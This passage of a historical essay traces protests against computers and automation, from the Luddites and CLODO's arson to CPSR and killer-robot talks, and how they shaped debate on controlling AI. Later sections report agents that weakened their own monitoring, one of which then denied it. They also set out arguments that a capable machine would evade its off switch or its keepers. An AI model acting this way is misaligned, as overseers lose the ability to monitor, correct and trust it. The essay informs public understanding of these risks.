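The government responded with a bill to punish frame-breaking with death instead of transportation to a penal colony for 7 to 14 years. The poet Lord Byron opposed it on 27 February 1812 in his first speech to the House of Lords, which History of Information's *Lord Byron Defends the Luddites in his Maiden Speech* reprints. The bill became law on 20 March. Judges preferred to use older laws and seem to have sentenced nobody to death under the new one, but the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813, some of them for the murder of a mill owner. Soon afterwards, Parliament replaced the death penalty for frame-breaking with transportation for life, but it restored the death penalty in 1817.

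Binfield attributes the end of the movement to soldiers and spies, cheaper food, the lifting of wartime limits on trade, and some concessions by employers on pay and on how they used the machines. The Luddites won these concessions but no law. A bill to regulate the stocking trade passed the Commons in 1812 but failed in the Lords. The journalist Brian Merchant, quoted in National Geographic's *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against the machine … literally*, says the workers feared a factory system that would "leave them subservient to bosses".

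In April 1980 a French group set fire to files and computers at Philips Data Systems in Toulouse and, within days, attacked the computer maker CII-Honeywell-Bull. It called itself the Comité Liquidant ou Détournant les Ordinateurs (roughly, the committee for liquidating or subverting computers), whose initials, CLODO, spell a slang word for a tramp. In its statement to the newspaper *Libération*, CLODO (1980) described its members as IT workers and the computer as "the preferred tool of the dominant", used to exploit people, keep files on them and repress them. The group burned the offices of the British firm ICL in May, bombed a software company in September and set fire to a Paris insurance company in December. Two of its bombs near Paris failed. After a two-year gap, it bombed a government computer centre outside Toulouse. The statement's English translator counts about a dozen attacks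 by 1983.

The French researcher Félix Tréguer groups CLODO with hackers such as Germany's Chaos Computer Club. His *Résister aux sociétés de contrôle, subvertir l'informatique dominante* (2019) describes them as sharing technical skill and opposition to the dominant model of computerisation. CLODO feared almost the opposite of what Weizenbaum did. It expected the computers to work, and to do what the police and managers wanted. The police never caught the arsonists, and no firm or ministry is known to have changed a system because of them. France had passed its data protection law in 1978, before the arson, and one newspaper article had done a good deal to bring it about.

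### Wiener's refusal and the unions

Late in 1946 an engineer working on guided missiles asked Norbert Wiener for a copy of a report Wiener had written for the government during the war. Wiener refused, and *The Atlantic Monthly* printed his letter in January 1947 under the title "A Scientist Rebels". He argued that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, giving out scientific information was not necessarily innocent, and that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain. He wrote that he did not expect to publish any future work that might "do damage in the hands of irresponsible militarists". He added that the engineer was free to ask the government for the report.

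Wiener knew how little one scientist's refusal could do. In *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948), he wrote that scientists could not suppress the new techniques of automatic control. If the scrupulous ones withdrew, they would leave the work to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". The best they could do was to explain the work to the public and keep their own research far from war and exploitation. He had very slight hope that the good would outweigh the harm.

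Wiener took his warning to the labour movement because he expected automatic factories to replace routine mental work, as steam shovels had replaced digging by hand. One or two senior people in the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a large American union federation, gave him a sympathetic hearing, but nothing came of it. Wiener blamed union officials' training, which he wrote had prepared them to deal with shop stewards and wage disputes but not with larger questions about the existence of labour.

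In August 1949 Norbert Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, head of the car workers' union. An industrial company had asked Wiener for advice on automatic control, and he had refused. He guessed that factories without employees would cause a crisis within ten to twenty years, and that under existing arrangements the unemployment would be disastrous. He offered to support Reuther if the union either started producing such machinery first and kept the profits for workers, or tried to suppress the ideas altogether. Reuther telegraphed that he was deeply interested, and they met in 1950, but they never set up anything together.

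In 1955 Reuther's union won a contract that required Ford to top up the unemployment pay of workers it laid off. This softened the effects of automation but left Ford to choose the machines. Norwegian unions later got closer to what Wiener had wanted. In the early 1970s the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with the Iron and Metal Workers' Union to study the planning systems that managers were installing, and in 1975 a national agreement gave workers the right to information about new computer systems and a say in their design. The unions had won, through negotiation, some of the control over machines that the Luddites had also wanted.

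### The cybernation alarm

In 1962 the social psychologist Donald Michael published *Cybernation: The Silent Conquest*, a pamphlet from the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions in California. "Cybernation" was his word for automation directed by computers. He expected it to take the jobs of clerks and middle managers as well as factory workers, and he doubted that retraining would help much. He also thought government would come to depend on computer systems that few citizens or politicians could understand. Weizenbaum made a similar complaint ten years later.

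On 22 March 1964 a committee of about 35 writers, academics and activists, including the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*, about revolutions in cybernation, weapons and human rights. The committee argued that machines could now produce almost without limit while needing fewer and fewer workers, and that more and more people would end up with nothing because most got their share of the output through a job. It asked for an adequate income for every person as a right, whether or not they worked.

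Congress set up a commission on automation that August, and Reuther was one of its members. Its report, *Technology and the American Economy*, came out in February 1966. The commission accepted that technology destroyed particular jobs but denied that it was destroying work in general. Its reasoning depends on a simple relation. If hours of work stay the same,

growth in jobs ≈ growth in output − growth in output per hour

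The commission found that output per hour had grown by about 2 per cent a year before the end of the Second World War and by a little over 3 per cent since. If output per hour grows by 3.2 per cent a year and the number of people wanting work grows by 1.5 per cent, total output has to grow by about 4.7 per cent to keep unemployment steady. The American economy grew more slowly than that in the late 1950s and faster in the mid-1960s. Unemployment fell from 6.7 per cent in 1961 to 3.8 per cent in 1966, which is hard to explain if machines were making workers unnecessary.

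The commission was right about its own decade, but its conclusion depended on the rate of change it had measured. It would not hold if output per hour grew much faster or if machines could do the new jobs as well as the old ones. The commission was also closer to the memorandum than its reputation suggests. It proposed half a million public jobs for people who could not find work and asked Congress to study a minimum income. Congress did not create the jobs. The phrase "triple revolution" outlasted the proposals, and Martin Luther King used it in a sermon in Washington on 31 March 1968, four days before his murder.

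### Punched cards as a symbol

In 1964 the University of California at Berkeley enrolled its students using punched cards printed with a warning not to fold, spindle or mutilate them. That autumn the university stopped students from recruiting and raising money for political causes on a strip of pavement where they had long done so. The protesters, who called themselves the Free Speech Movement, punched the movement's initials into cards and wore cards around their necks with a request not to fold, bend, spindle or mutilate a student.

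On 2 December Mario Savio, one of the student leaders at Berkeley, told a crowd that there comes a time when people have to put their bodies on the gears of the machine, by which he meant the university. Police arrested about 800 people who had occupied the administration building. Within a week the professors voted 824 to 115 for the students' main demands, and in January the university accepted most of them. Nobody went on strike over the enrolment system, and Berkeley kept using punched cards. The protest changed a rule about political speech and left behind a slogan that people soon used to oppose government data banks.

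The attacks on campus computer centres over the next few years were less symbolic, since computers were expensive and universities could not ignore a threat to them. In January 1969, students at Sir George Williams University in Montreal occupied the ninth-floor computer centre to protest against the university's handling of a complaint by Caribbean students that a biology lecturer was racist. The occupation lasted two weeks and ended on 11 February with riot police, nearly a hundred arrests, a fire, punched cards all over the street below, and about $2 million in damage. The university reinstated the lecturer, and two years later it adopted a code of rights and created an ombudsman to hear complaints. In 2022 its successor, Concordia University, apologised.

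In May 1970, just after American troops had entered Cambodia, protesters seized the computing centre at New York University. Its main computer belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission, so the machine had some connection to what they were protesting. They demanded $100,000 for the bail of a jailed Black Panther. They lit a fuse as they left, but mathematicians put it out. On 24 August, four men blew up a van beside a University of Wisconsin building that housed the Army Mathematics Research Center. The explosion killed Robert Fassnacht, a physicist who did no work for the Army, and barely damaged the centre.

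### Computer professionals against their own industry

Computer People for Peace, a network of anti-war computer workers, began in New York in 1968 or 1969 and had about 200 members. The Outline's *Remembering the '70s activist group that tried to save us* recounts its short life. In 1971 it called activists to a large computer conference in Atlantic City to protest the use of information systems for social control, racism in companies and unemployment caused by automation. It also raised $100,000 bail for Clark Squire, a Black Panther and fellow computer worker, but the judge refused to release him.

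In 1972 the group told Congress that its members could not honestly promise to design data banks that would protect the public. It wanted to ban passing data between agencies and selling it. It also wanted people to be told regularly what each data bank held about them, and to be able to have that information changed or destroyed. The privacy laws of the following years gave people weaker versions of some of these rights, but other critics had asked for them too, and no evidence links the laws to this group, which had broken up by 1974.

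Its better-known successor began in October 1981, when computer scientists at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto and at Stanford started discussing nuclear war by electronic message, according to Stanford University Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Records, 1980-2007* (2025). In 1982 they took the name Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), after a doctors' group that campaigned against nuclear weapons. One founder, Severo Ornstein, had worked on SAGE, an early computer network for American air defence.

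*From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) describes the founders arguing over whether to object that automated weapons were wrong or that they would not work. They mostly chose to say that the weapons would not work. In 1984 Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman attacked the Pentagon's Strategic Computing Initiative, a programme to build an autonomous vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to manage battles at sea. They wrote that AI systems, like all computer systems, "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations", and should therefore make no decisions where a mistake could be devastating. Their protest was about loss of control in the strict sense, and came about twenty years before organised AI safety research.

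Arguing that the software would fail gave the group authority, because its members were criticising work that could have paid their own salaries. But the argument didn't help members who thought that even a reliable missile shield would be a bad idea, and an engineer could always reply, as McCarthy did, that more effort would make the software reliable. After the Cold War, Finn and DuPont write, arguments about unreliable software lost much of their force.

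It's hard to say what CPSR achieved against the military programmes. The Strategic Computing Initiative went ahead with wide support among computer scientists, many of whom wanted the money for their field, and spent about $1 billion in ten years. CPSR also circulated the essays that Parnas wrote when he resigned from the Star Wars panel. Separately, about 6,500 university scientists and engineers signed a pledge to refuse Star Wars money. Wiener had refused military work in a letter to a magazine, but this was an organised boycott. The government spent some $22 billion without building the shield. The end of the Cold War probably did more to stop the programme than any protest, although the critics had made it much harder to claim that the shield would be perfect.

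A less famous campaign has a better claim to success. In the late 1980s the FBI wanted to expand its national crime database, and Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) warned that the system was unreliable and might flag innocent people. In 1989 the FBI rejected a proposal to use the database to track suspects who had not been charged. Finn and DuPont credit CPSR's analysis with making the FBI drop the database itself, but the database still exists, and their source is CPSR's own president.

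CPSR had 3,100 members in 21 local chapters at its height in 1988–89, but then ran short of money. In 1990 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a new group that defended civil liberties online, helped to give CPSR $275,000 for work on that subject, and CPSR's attention moved from weapons to privacy and access to networks. Its membership fell to 1,800 by 1995. In the notice announcing its dissolution, Public Sphere Project's *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*, a former member observed that the issues raised by the computerisation of war had not gone away.

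In the mid-1980s Clifford Johnson, who worked with computers at Stanford, sued the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, over launch on warning. His claim resembled Wiener's point about understanding that comes too late. Under the American constitution, Congress declares war and the president commands the forces. Johnson argued that if the missiles had to leave within minutes of a warning, nobody would have time to make a real decision, so the government had unlawfully handed the decision to computers and to the officers who read them.

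In 1988 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of Johnson's case without ruling on whether he was right. It held that the case raised a political question, meaning one that American courts leave to Congress and the president. A judge would have had to assess secret war plans and determine how many minutes a president needs to make a decision. Johnson's argument was at least as serious as many that courts hear, but a court was perhaps poorly suited to test it.

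### Customers who could leave

On Friday 13 October 1989, two years after the 1987 crash, the Dow fell by 190 points, or about 7 per cent, after a deal to buy the parent company of United Airlines collapsed. Small investors and the heads of large companies blamed program trading, in which computers buy or sell baskets of shares at once. The news about United had plainly started the fall, but it was never clear how much program trading added to it.

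But these protesters were the brokers' customers. Kemper, a large fund manager, said it would stop trading through brokers that practised index arbitrage, the computerised trade between futures and shares, for their own profit. By the end of the month several of the biggest Wall Street firms had suspended it for their own accounts.

In response to the protest, the New York Stock Exchange adopted a rule in the summer of 1990 that restricted index arbitrage whenever the Dow had moved 50 points from the previous day's close. After a 50-point fall, arbitrageurs could sell a share only when its price had just risen. The threshold was set in points, like that of the market-wide halt, so it shrank as a percentage of the Dow as the index rose. Fifty points was 1.7 per cent of the index at 2,900 but only about half of 1 per cent at 9,300, and by 1998 the rule took effect on most trading days. The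 exchange switched to a percentage threshold in 1999 and dropped the rule in 2007 because it had decided that the rule did little to calm prices.

In 1990 the software company Lotus and the credit bureau Equifax announced a set of discs on which small businesses could look up the names, addresses, estimated incomes and buying habits of about 120 million Americans. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) was among the critics. The protest spread by email, then still a novelty, and some 30,000 people asked the companies to remove their names. Lotus and Equifax cancelled the product in January 1991, before it went on sale. This was the clearest success of any computer protest of the period, partly because the companies had not yet earned any money from the discs.

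Facebook introduced its News Feed on 5 September 2006. Until then, users had to visit a friend's page to see what the friend had been doing. The feed collected this information, including news of breakups, and showed it to all of that person's friends on the site. Ben Parr, a student at Northwestern University, started a protest group on Facebook, and within days about 700,000 of the site's fewer than 10 million users had joined. They objected to the exposure, and hardly anyone complained that a program was choosing what they saw.

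Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, first told users to calm down. Three days later he apologised and added a few settings that let users control which actions the feed would report. Facebook kept the feed, and users spent more time on the site than before. The protest had spread quickly partly because the feed showed users' friends whenever they joined the protest group, so Facebook could read the protest as proof that the product worked. The feed later ranked political news for billions of people.

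### The campaign against killer robots

In April 2013, the year CPSR dissolved, about 65 people from 30 organisations met in London to prepare a new campaign, according to Article 36's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London*. The next day, in *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots demanded a treaty to ban weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, before anyone used them.

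The United States already had a policy on autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *First year of campaigning* points out that the Pentagon issued it in November 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch, one of the campaign's founders, published a report on the subject. That was too soon for the report to have caused the policy. The policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which doesn't necessarily mean that a person approves each shot.

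Campaigners had reason to think governments could ban autonomous weapons in advance. In 1995 governments banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely. They did so under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that now covers the talks on autonomous weapons. However, few armies badly wanted blinding lasers, whereas the strongest military powers want autonomous weapons. Decisions under the treaty also need consensus, so one country can block the rest. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and *UN* (2025), a Human Rights Watch press release, names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the countries that most notably blocked proposals to negotiate a binding treaty.

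The campaign had more success where decisions needed only a majority. In December 2024 the United Nations General Assembly voted by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution on autonomous weapons. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Before a conference in Geneva in November 2026, Human Rights Watch asked governments in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) to hold one year of negotiations on a new protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations.

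The conference ended in the early hours of Saturday 21 November with less than that. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that, according to the conference president, some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" and governments agreed on "develop" instead. A group of government experts now has two years to work out an instrument and will also recommend whether the rules should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) says the rules could be legally binding or optional.

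Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC (2026)), and the campaign complained of a "watered-down mandate". In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that drones able to strike targets on their own have already been used in war, although not widely. The campaign's original demand, a ban in advance, is therefore becoming harder to achieve. The campaigners could still take the talks out of Geneva, as an earlier coalition did with the landmine treaty of 1997. A treaty of that kind would bind only the countries that signed it, and Russia and the United States still haven't joined the one on landmines.

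Article 36, a British group in the coalition, supplied the phrase "meaningful human control", which is now used throughout the debate. The phrase has spread partly because governments can endorse it without agreeing on whether it means more than the formal control that Patriot crews had in 2003.

### Leverage

The protests that quickly changed a product came from people whose business the owners needed, and who asked for something the owners could easily grant. Computer professionals often understood the dangers better, but governments could hire someone else, as Wiener had predicted. Norwegian workers had the help of both a union and a computer scientist, and they won the most lasting change, a standing right to take part in design.

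Some protests left only a word behind. "Luddite" became an insult for anyone who dislikes new technology, though the Luddites spent their lives working machines. "Cybernation" has almost disappeared from use.

| Protest | Main objection | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Luddites, 1811–16 | Low pay, shoddy goods, untrained workers | Some concessions on pay and use of machines; harsher penalties |
| Wiener, 1947–49 | Weapons; mass unemployment | Nothing directly |
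| *Triple Revolution*, 1964 | Incomes that depend on disappearing jobs | The 1966 commission rejected the forecast; no guaranteed income |
| Berkeley, 1964 | Limits on political activity | Rules on speech; the punched cards stayed |
| Campus computer centres, 1969–70 | Racism, the Vietnam war | A complaints system in Montreal |
| Computer People for Peace, about 1969–74 | Data banks, war, racism | Nothing traceable to the group |
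| Norwegian unions, 1970s | Managers' control of computer systems | A right to information and a say in design |
| CLODO, 1980–83 | Computers as tools of repression | Nothing known |
| CPSR, from 1981 | Unreliable weapons software; police files | The FBI dropped a plan to track suspects |
| Clifford Johnson, 1980s | Launch on warning | Nothing; the courts declined to decide |
| Program trading, 1989 | Sudden falls in share prices | Limits on index arbitrage, 1990–2007 |
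| Lotus and Equifax discs, 1990–91 | Sale of personal details | The companies cancelled the product |
| Facebook News Feed, 2006 | Exposure of personal news | New privacy settings; the feed stayed |
| Killer robots, from 2013 | Machines that choose whom to attack | Two more years of talks, and no binding rules by late 2026 |

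## What the later debate on controlling AI took from these warnings

Most of the protests changed little, but some of the warnings behind them reappeared once researchers began to worry about AI itself. Butler and Wiener can sound a lot like today's AI safety researchers, but the researchers may have reached the same ideas separately, especially ideas as old as the story of the genie. A citation or a borrowed term is better evidence of influence than a resemblance.

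### Joy's sources and Muehlhauser's timeline

In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. He feared that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines might copy themselves and spread beyond anyone's control, and he wanted scientists to give up some lines of research.

A passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil had alarmed Joy. It predicted that people would come to depend on machines so heavily that turning them off would amount to suicide. Kurzweil was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people with home-made bombs. Butler had made much the same point in 1863, and Joy's link to him came through the historian George Dyson's *Darwin Among the Machines*, which Joy quoted and which takes its title from Butler's letter. Joy also cited the Star Wars programme as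 a reason to doubt that anyone could build a shield against self-copying machines.

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, searched more systematically. In *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), which he posted under the name lukeprog, he listed new ideas that appeared between 1863 and 1993 about AI as a possible catastrophe. The list includes Butler, Turing and Good, along with several works of fiction. One is Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), in which machines ordered to serve people and guard them from harm interfere in everything people do and lobotomise anyone who resists.

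Wiener has no entry in the timeline and appears only in a comment, where Muehlhauser quotes a 1974 article by the philosopher Laszlo Versenyi about Wiener's "slave paradox", the wish for a machine that is both independent and obedient. Versenyi argued that such a machine would need all its owner's purposes built in for every situation that might arise, and that nobody knows their own purposes that well. A rule against harming people would not solve this, because the machine would still have to know what harms people in the long run.

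When a reader doubted that the history was worth the effort, Muehlhauser, one of the field's leaders, replied that it could reduce hero worship. He also said he might have found a good idea he had not met elsewhere, but added, "This did not turn out to be the case." He had searched the early literature only for arguments about AI as a catastrophe, which left out people such as Bainbridge and Perrow, who wrote about machines already in use.

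### Wiener's sentence and the off switch

Burden describes the alignment problem (making an AI system behave according to somebody's values) as a refinement of the old fear that creations will turn on their makers. At least Wiener's warning has a documented link to the later debate. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell quotes Wiener's sentence about putting the right purpose into the machine. A 2016 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues at Berkeley opens with the same sentence and calls it one of the earliest explanations of the problem.

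The Berkeley group also expressed the warning mathematically. Wiener had told people to be quite sure of the purpose they gave a machine. The group proposed that the machine should be uncertain about that purpose and treat what people do as evidence of what they want. In a related paper, they showed why such a machine might not disable its off switch.

Suppose a machine estimates a 70 per cent chance that its owner would welcome an action it is considering. A welcome action is worth 10 to the owner, and an unwelcome one is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If the machine asks first, and the owner blocks the action whenever it is unwelcome, the average is 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the machine does better by letting its owner stop it. If it were certain that the owner would welcome the action, asking would gain nothing.

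The argument weakens if the owner makes mistakes. The last column of this table gives the error rate above which the machine does better by ignoring the owner.

| Machine's confidence that the action is welcome | Value of acting at once | Value of asking an owner who is never wrong | Owner's error rate at which asking stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | about 10% |
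| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | about 2% |

A supervisor who is out of practice could easily be wrong one time in ten. The more confident the machine is, the more reliable its supervisor has to be for it to defer, and a machine that is confident and mistaken will override a supervisor who is right. The calculation also leaves out the time it takes to consult the supervisor, which was Wiener's other worry.

### The flash crash as a case study

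*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) uses the flash crash of 2010 as its main example of a feedback loop, and mentions a biology book listed on Amazon for millions of dollars in a footnote. Hammond and colleagues think flash crashes stand out for their speed. They argue that competition pushes traders to use programs that act much faster than the people overseeing them, and that the same could happen wherever agents compete. They also share the Bank of England's worry that a great many agents might depend on a few AI models.

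*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) borrows the example of the 2010 crash from Hammond and colleagues, but notes that the programs involved were not AI agents, which would have more flexible ways to exploit a disturbed market. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats the crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control, because the market fell in minutes but had taken years to become automated. That comparison is a stretch, since prices recovered within the hour and people lost no lasting power.

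Hammond and colleagues' summary of the case mentions the high-frequency traders but leaves out the mutual fund's selling program, whose 9 per cent rule treated heavy trading as a sign of available buyers. A designer could learn more from that rule than from the general point that fast programs react to one another.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, published in September 2026, fills some of the gap by simulating a market with trading agents built on language models. A fake headline barely moved the market when no agents were present. Crashes after the headline were rare with 100 agents and certain with 300. The agents caused these crashes even though they held fewer shares than a selling program that lowered prices by only 2.6 per cent without them. With 300 agents running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the same program caused a flash crash in 94 per cent of runs. Agents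 using Google's Gemini bought some of the falling shares, and it took 800 of them to cause a crash nearly as often.

### Automation bias becomes a legal term

In the 1990s psychologists began to write about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system produces, mostly in connection with cockpits. The term entered European law in 2024 with the European Union's AI Act. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it with a button or something similar. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

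The law doesn't cite its sources, but the term is specific enough to show that the research reached the people who wrote it, though they used only part of it. Awareness is a weak defence, as the doctors in Pakistan showed when they followed planted errors despite their training. Bainbridge wanted operators to keep in practice by doing the work themselves for part of each shift, but Article 14 doesn't require this.

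The article also has no practical force yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed many of them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Systems used for purposes such as hiring, credit assessment and policing now have until 2 December 2027. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into products, and explains that companies needed technical standards before they could comply.

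### Thirty years of the New York Times

Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, measured how often the *New York Times* connected AI with loss of control. From the more than 3 million articles it published between January 1986 and mid-2016, they picked out about 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid workers rated each paragraph for relevance to AI and for optimism, and marked which hopes and fears from a list it expressed. Fast and Horvitz then calculated the share of each year's AI articles that expressed each hope or fear.

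The share of AI coverage that expressed fear of losing control was more than three times as high in the most recent years as in the 1980s. Coverage of AI grew sharply after 2009, but optimistic coverage remained two to three times as common as pessimistic coverage.

The numbers behind the tripling are small. The workers found only 231 mentions of loss of control over thirty years, so the researchers counted a paragraph if even one of the three workers had marked it. When they tested this rule on a different fear, about military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it picked out were wrong. If the same error rate held for loss of control, about 190 mentions would be genuine, or roughly six a year. One of the articles they quote, from 2009, describes a meeting where computer scientists debated limits on research. Horvitz, one of the researchers, had organised that meeting, so he helped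 create some of the coverage he later counted.

The study counted only articles that mentioned AI or a robot, so it would have left out an article about the 1987 crash or the Bank of New York's software that mentioned neither. It shows that fear of losing control became more common in writing about AI. It can't show whether people had become more afraid of automatic systems in general or had started to use a different name for an old fear.

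### What counts as losing control now

Chin and colleagues define control broadly, in terms of setting and achieving goals, and trace many modern ideas of control to Wiener's *Cybernetics*. One of their four conditions for control, "requisite variety", also comes from cybernetics. It means having enough different responses to deal with whatever the world produces. For example, a court that can check ten disputed documents a week loses control of its work if AI tools let people submit a thousand fakes, even though no machine has taken charge.

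Most current definitions are narrower. Somani and colleagues (2025), quoted by Chin and colleagues, define AI loss of control as situations in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with potentially catastrophic results. Wiener's 1960 warning applied even to machines that were neither autonomous nor general-purpose. Which of the old cases are relevant therefore depends on the definition.

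| Case | Somani and colleagues | International AI Safety Report | Chin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | No: the programs could only trade | No: people regained control within the hour | Yes, for investors who could not sell at a fair price |
| Horizon | No: it was accounting software | No | Yes, for the sub-postmasters |
| An AI agent that weakens its own monitoring | Yes, if the harm could be severe | Not if its owners can repair the monitoring | Yes, for owners who can no longer see what it does |

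The narrow definitions keep attention on the worst outcomes. But someone who uses only these definitions will find almost no history to learn from, and may conclude that the problem has no precedent.

### Machines that nobody wrote

People had written every line of the programs that Weizenbaum called incomprehensible, so a patient programmer could in principle find the line that caused a problem. Engineers instead train a modern AI model by adjusting an enormous number of settings, called weights, until its output scores well. Samuel's checkers program also adjusted its own weights, but Samuel had chosen what each one measured.

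Modern models are also general. NORAD's computers could raise a false alarm, but they could not write messages of their own. When a machine does one job, its owners can often set a limit in advance, as Knight Capital could have done with its $2 million account. It is much harder to choose a single number that would stop an agent before it does harm if the agent can write software, send messages and buy things.

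Some systems have also acted against the people supervising them. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that AI agents doing routine coding work had weakened parts of the system that monitored them, and that one had then wrongly denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, the agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards but had taken ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. That resembles the monkey's paw, which grants wishes too literally. OpenAI said it had no "satisfying explanation" and was testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify doing so. The older machines could also defeat supervision, but only by accident, as when the Therac-25 failed to show an overdose because the beam had swamped its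 detectors.

People draw very different conclusions from the history of these warnings. Morris (2026), in *VET*, sorts public arguments about AI into narratives of hype, doom, denial and normalcy, and worries that the exaggerated ones leave the public worse informed. Doom, denial and normalcy roughly match three ways of reading that history.

### The old remedies still work

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that slow change in people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects. Aligning the AI is only one of the many defences they want, and they call society's resilience the most neglected.

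These papers don't discuss missile warnings or autopilots, but much in that history supports them. The best of the old safeguards worked without anyone having to understand the machine. An automatic trading limit stops a bad order whether it comes from a forgotten function or a trained model. The Therac-20's circuits could block the beam whatever the software did. OpenAI's agents could weaken their monitoring partly because they could change the code it ran on. Engineers have long known how to put a safeguard out of reach of the system it controls. In the simulated market of *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, hard limits combined with a faster way of responding stopped the crashes.

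There are two difficulties. Regulators and manufacturers adopted most of these remedies after a disaster, but a new kind of machine could cause its first disaster before anyone has decided where the limits should go. Organisations also sometimes change quickly, as when Facebook gave its News Feed to every user on the same day.

The other difficulty is that people may supervise AI badly. Narayanan and Kapoor set out their view at greater length in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. According to the critical reply *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. But Bainbridge thought people are bad at watching a machine that usually works, and research has measured this weakness. If most jobs come to consist of such watching, the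 remedy will depend on people doing it well.

### A capable machine will get round them

In 1970, I. J. Good responded to the suggestion that people keep a hand on the power switch of an ultraintelligent machine. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he wrote that the machine could recommend its own operators, choosing well-paid older men who were not worried about losing their jobs. It could later replace them with robots and have anyone who objected ridiculed as "Ludditeniks". Good concluded that people should watch the machine's motivations, as they watch those of politicians.

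Later researchers generalised the argument. A machine can reach almost any goal more easily if nobody switches it off or changes that goal. A machine that plans well enough will therefore treat its off switch as an obstacle, even if its makers never gave it a wish to survive, and it can look for ways round the switch. The more work people hand over to it, the more ways it will have. Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that locking such a machine up would not help, because if it thought a million times faster than its keepers, it would have years to think of "helpful advice" that happened to set it free.

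If this is right, most of the old cases are poor guides, because they involved accidents, such as the radar at Thule mistaking the moon for an attack, rather than deliberate deception. Parnas's argument about Star Wars is a better guide. He doubted that anyone could trust software that had to work against an opponent who would study it and choose the moment of attack, and Good's machine would be that kind of opponent. Competition could also persuade people to remove the safeguards themselves. The writer Cade argued in 1966 (see the timeline) that a government would get worse advice if it limited the information it gave such a machine, but would in effect hand over control if it set no limits.

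There is little evidence for this reading so far. OpenAI's agents may have misread an instruction, and the company could still detect and repair what they had done. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* notes that arguments for a sudden takeover usually rest on general assumptions and do not spell out the physical steps. Its own example comes from fiction, and its historical precedent is the Chilean coup of 1973, which involved no machine. But a precedent would be missing even if the argument were right, since nobody had built a machine capable enough to test it. The argument will look more or less plausible as companies learn why agents sometimes weaken their own supervision.

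### These were false alarms

Pessimists Archive, a newsletter that collects old fears about new technology, recounts Wiener's quarrel with Samuel and concludes that Wiener's prophecies "didn't come true", and neither did Butler's. It adds, with some sarcasm, that this time, like last time, is different. The newsletter draws on a 1949 essay that *The New York Times* commissioned but did not print, in which Wiener predicted an "industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" and warned that people could live well with machines or "be arrogant and die".

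The forecasts with dates are the strongest evidence for this reading. Wiener expected an unemployment crisis within ten to twenty years, and Good guessed that machines would begin to transform science by 1978. *The Triple Revolution* was wrong about jobs in the 1960s. Frequent false alarms also do harm, because they teach people to ignore later warnings.

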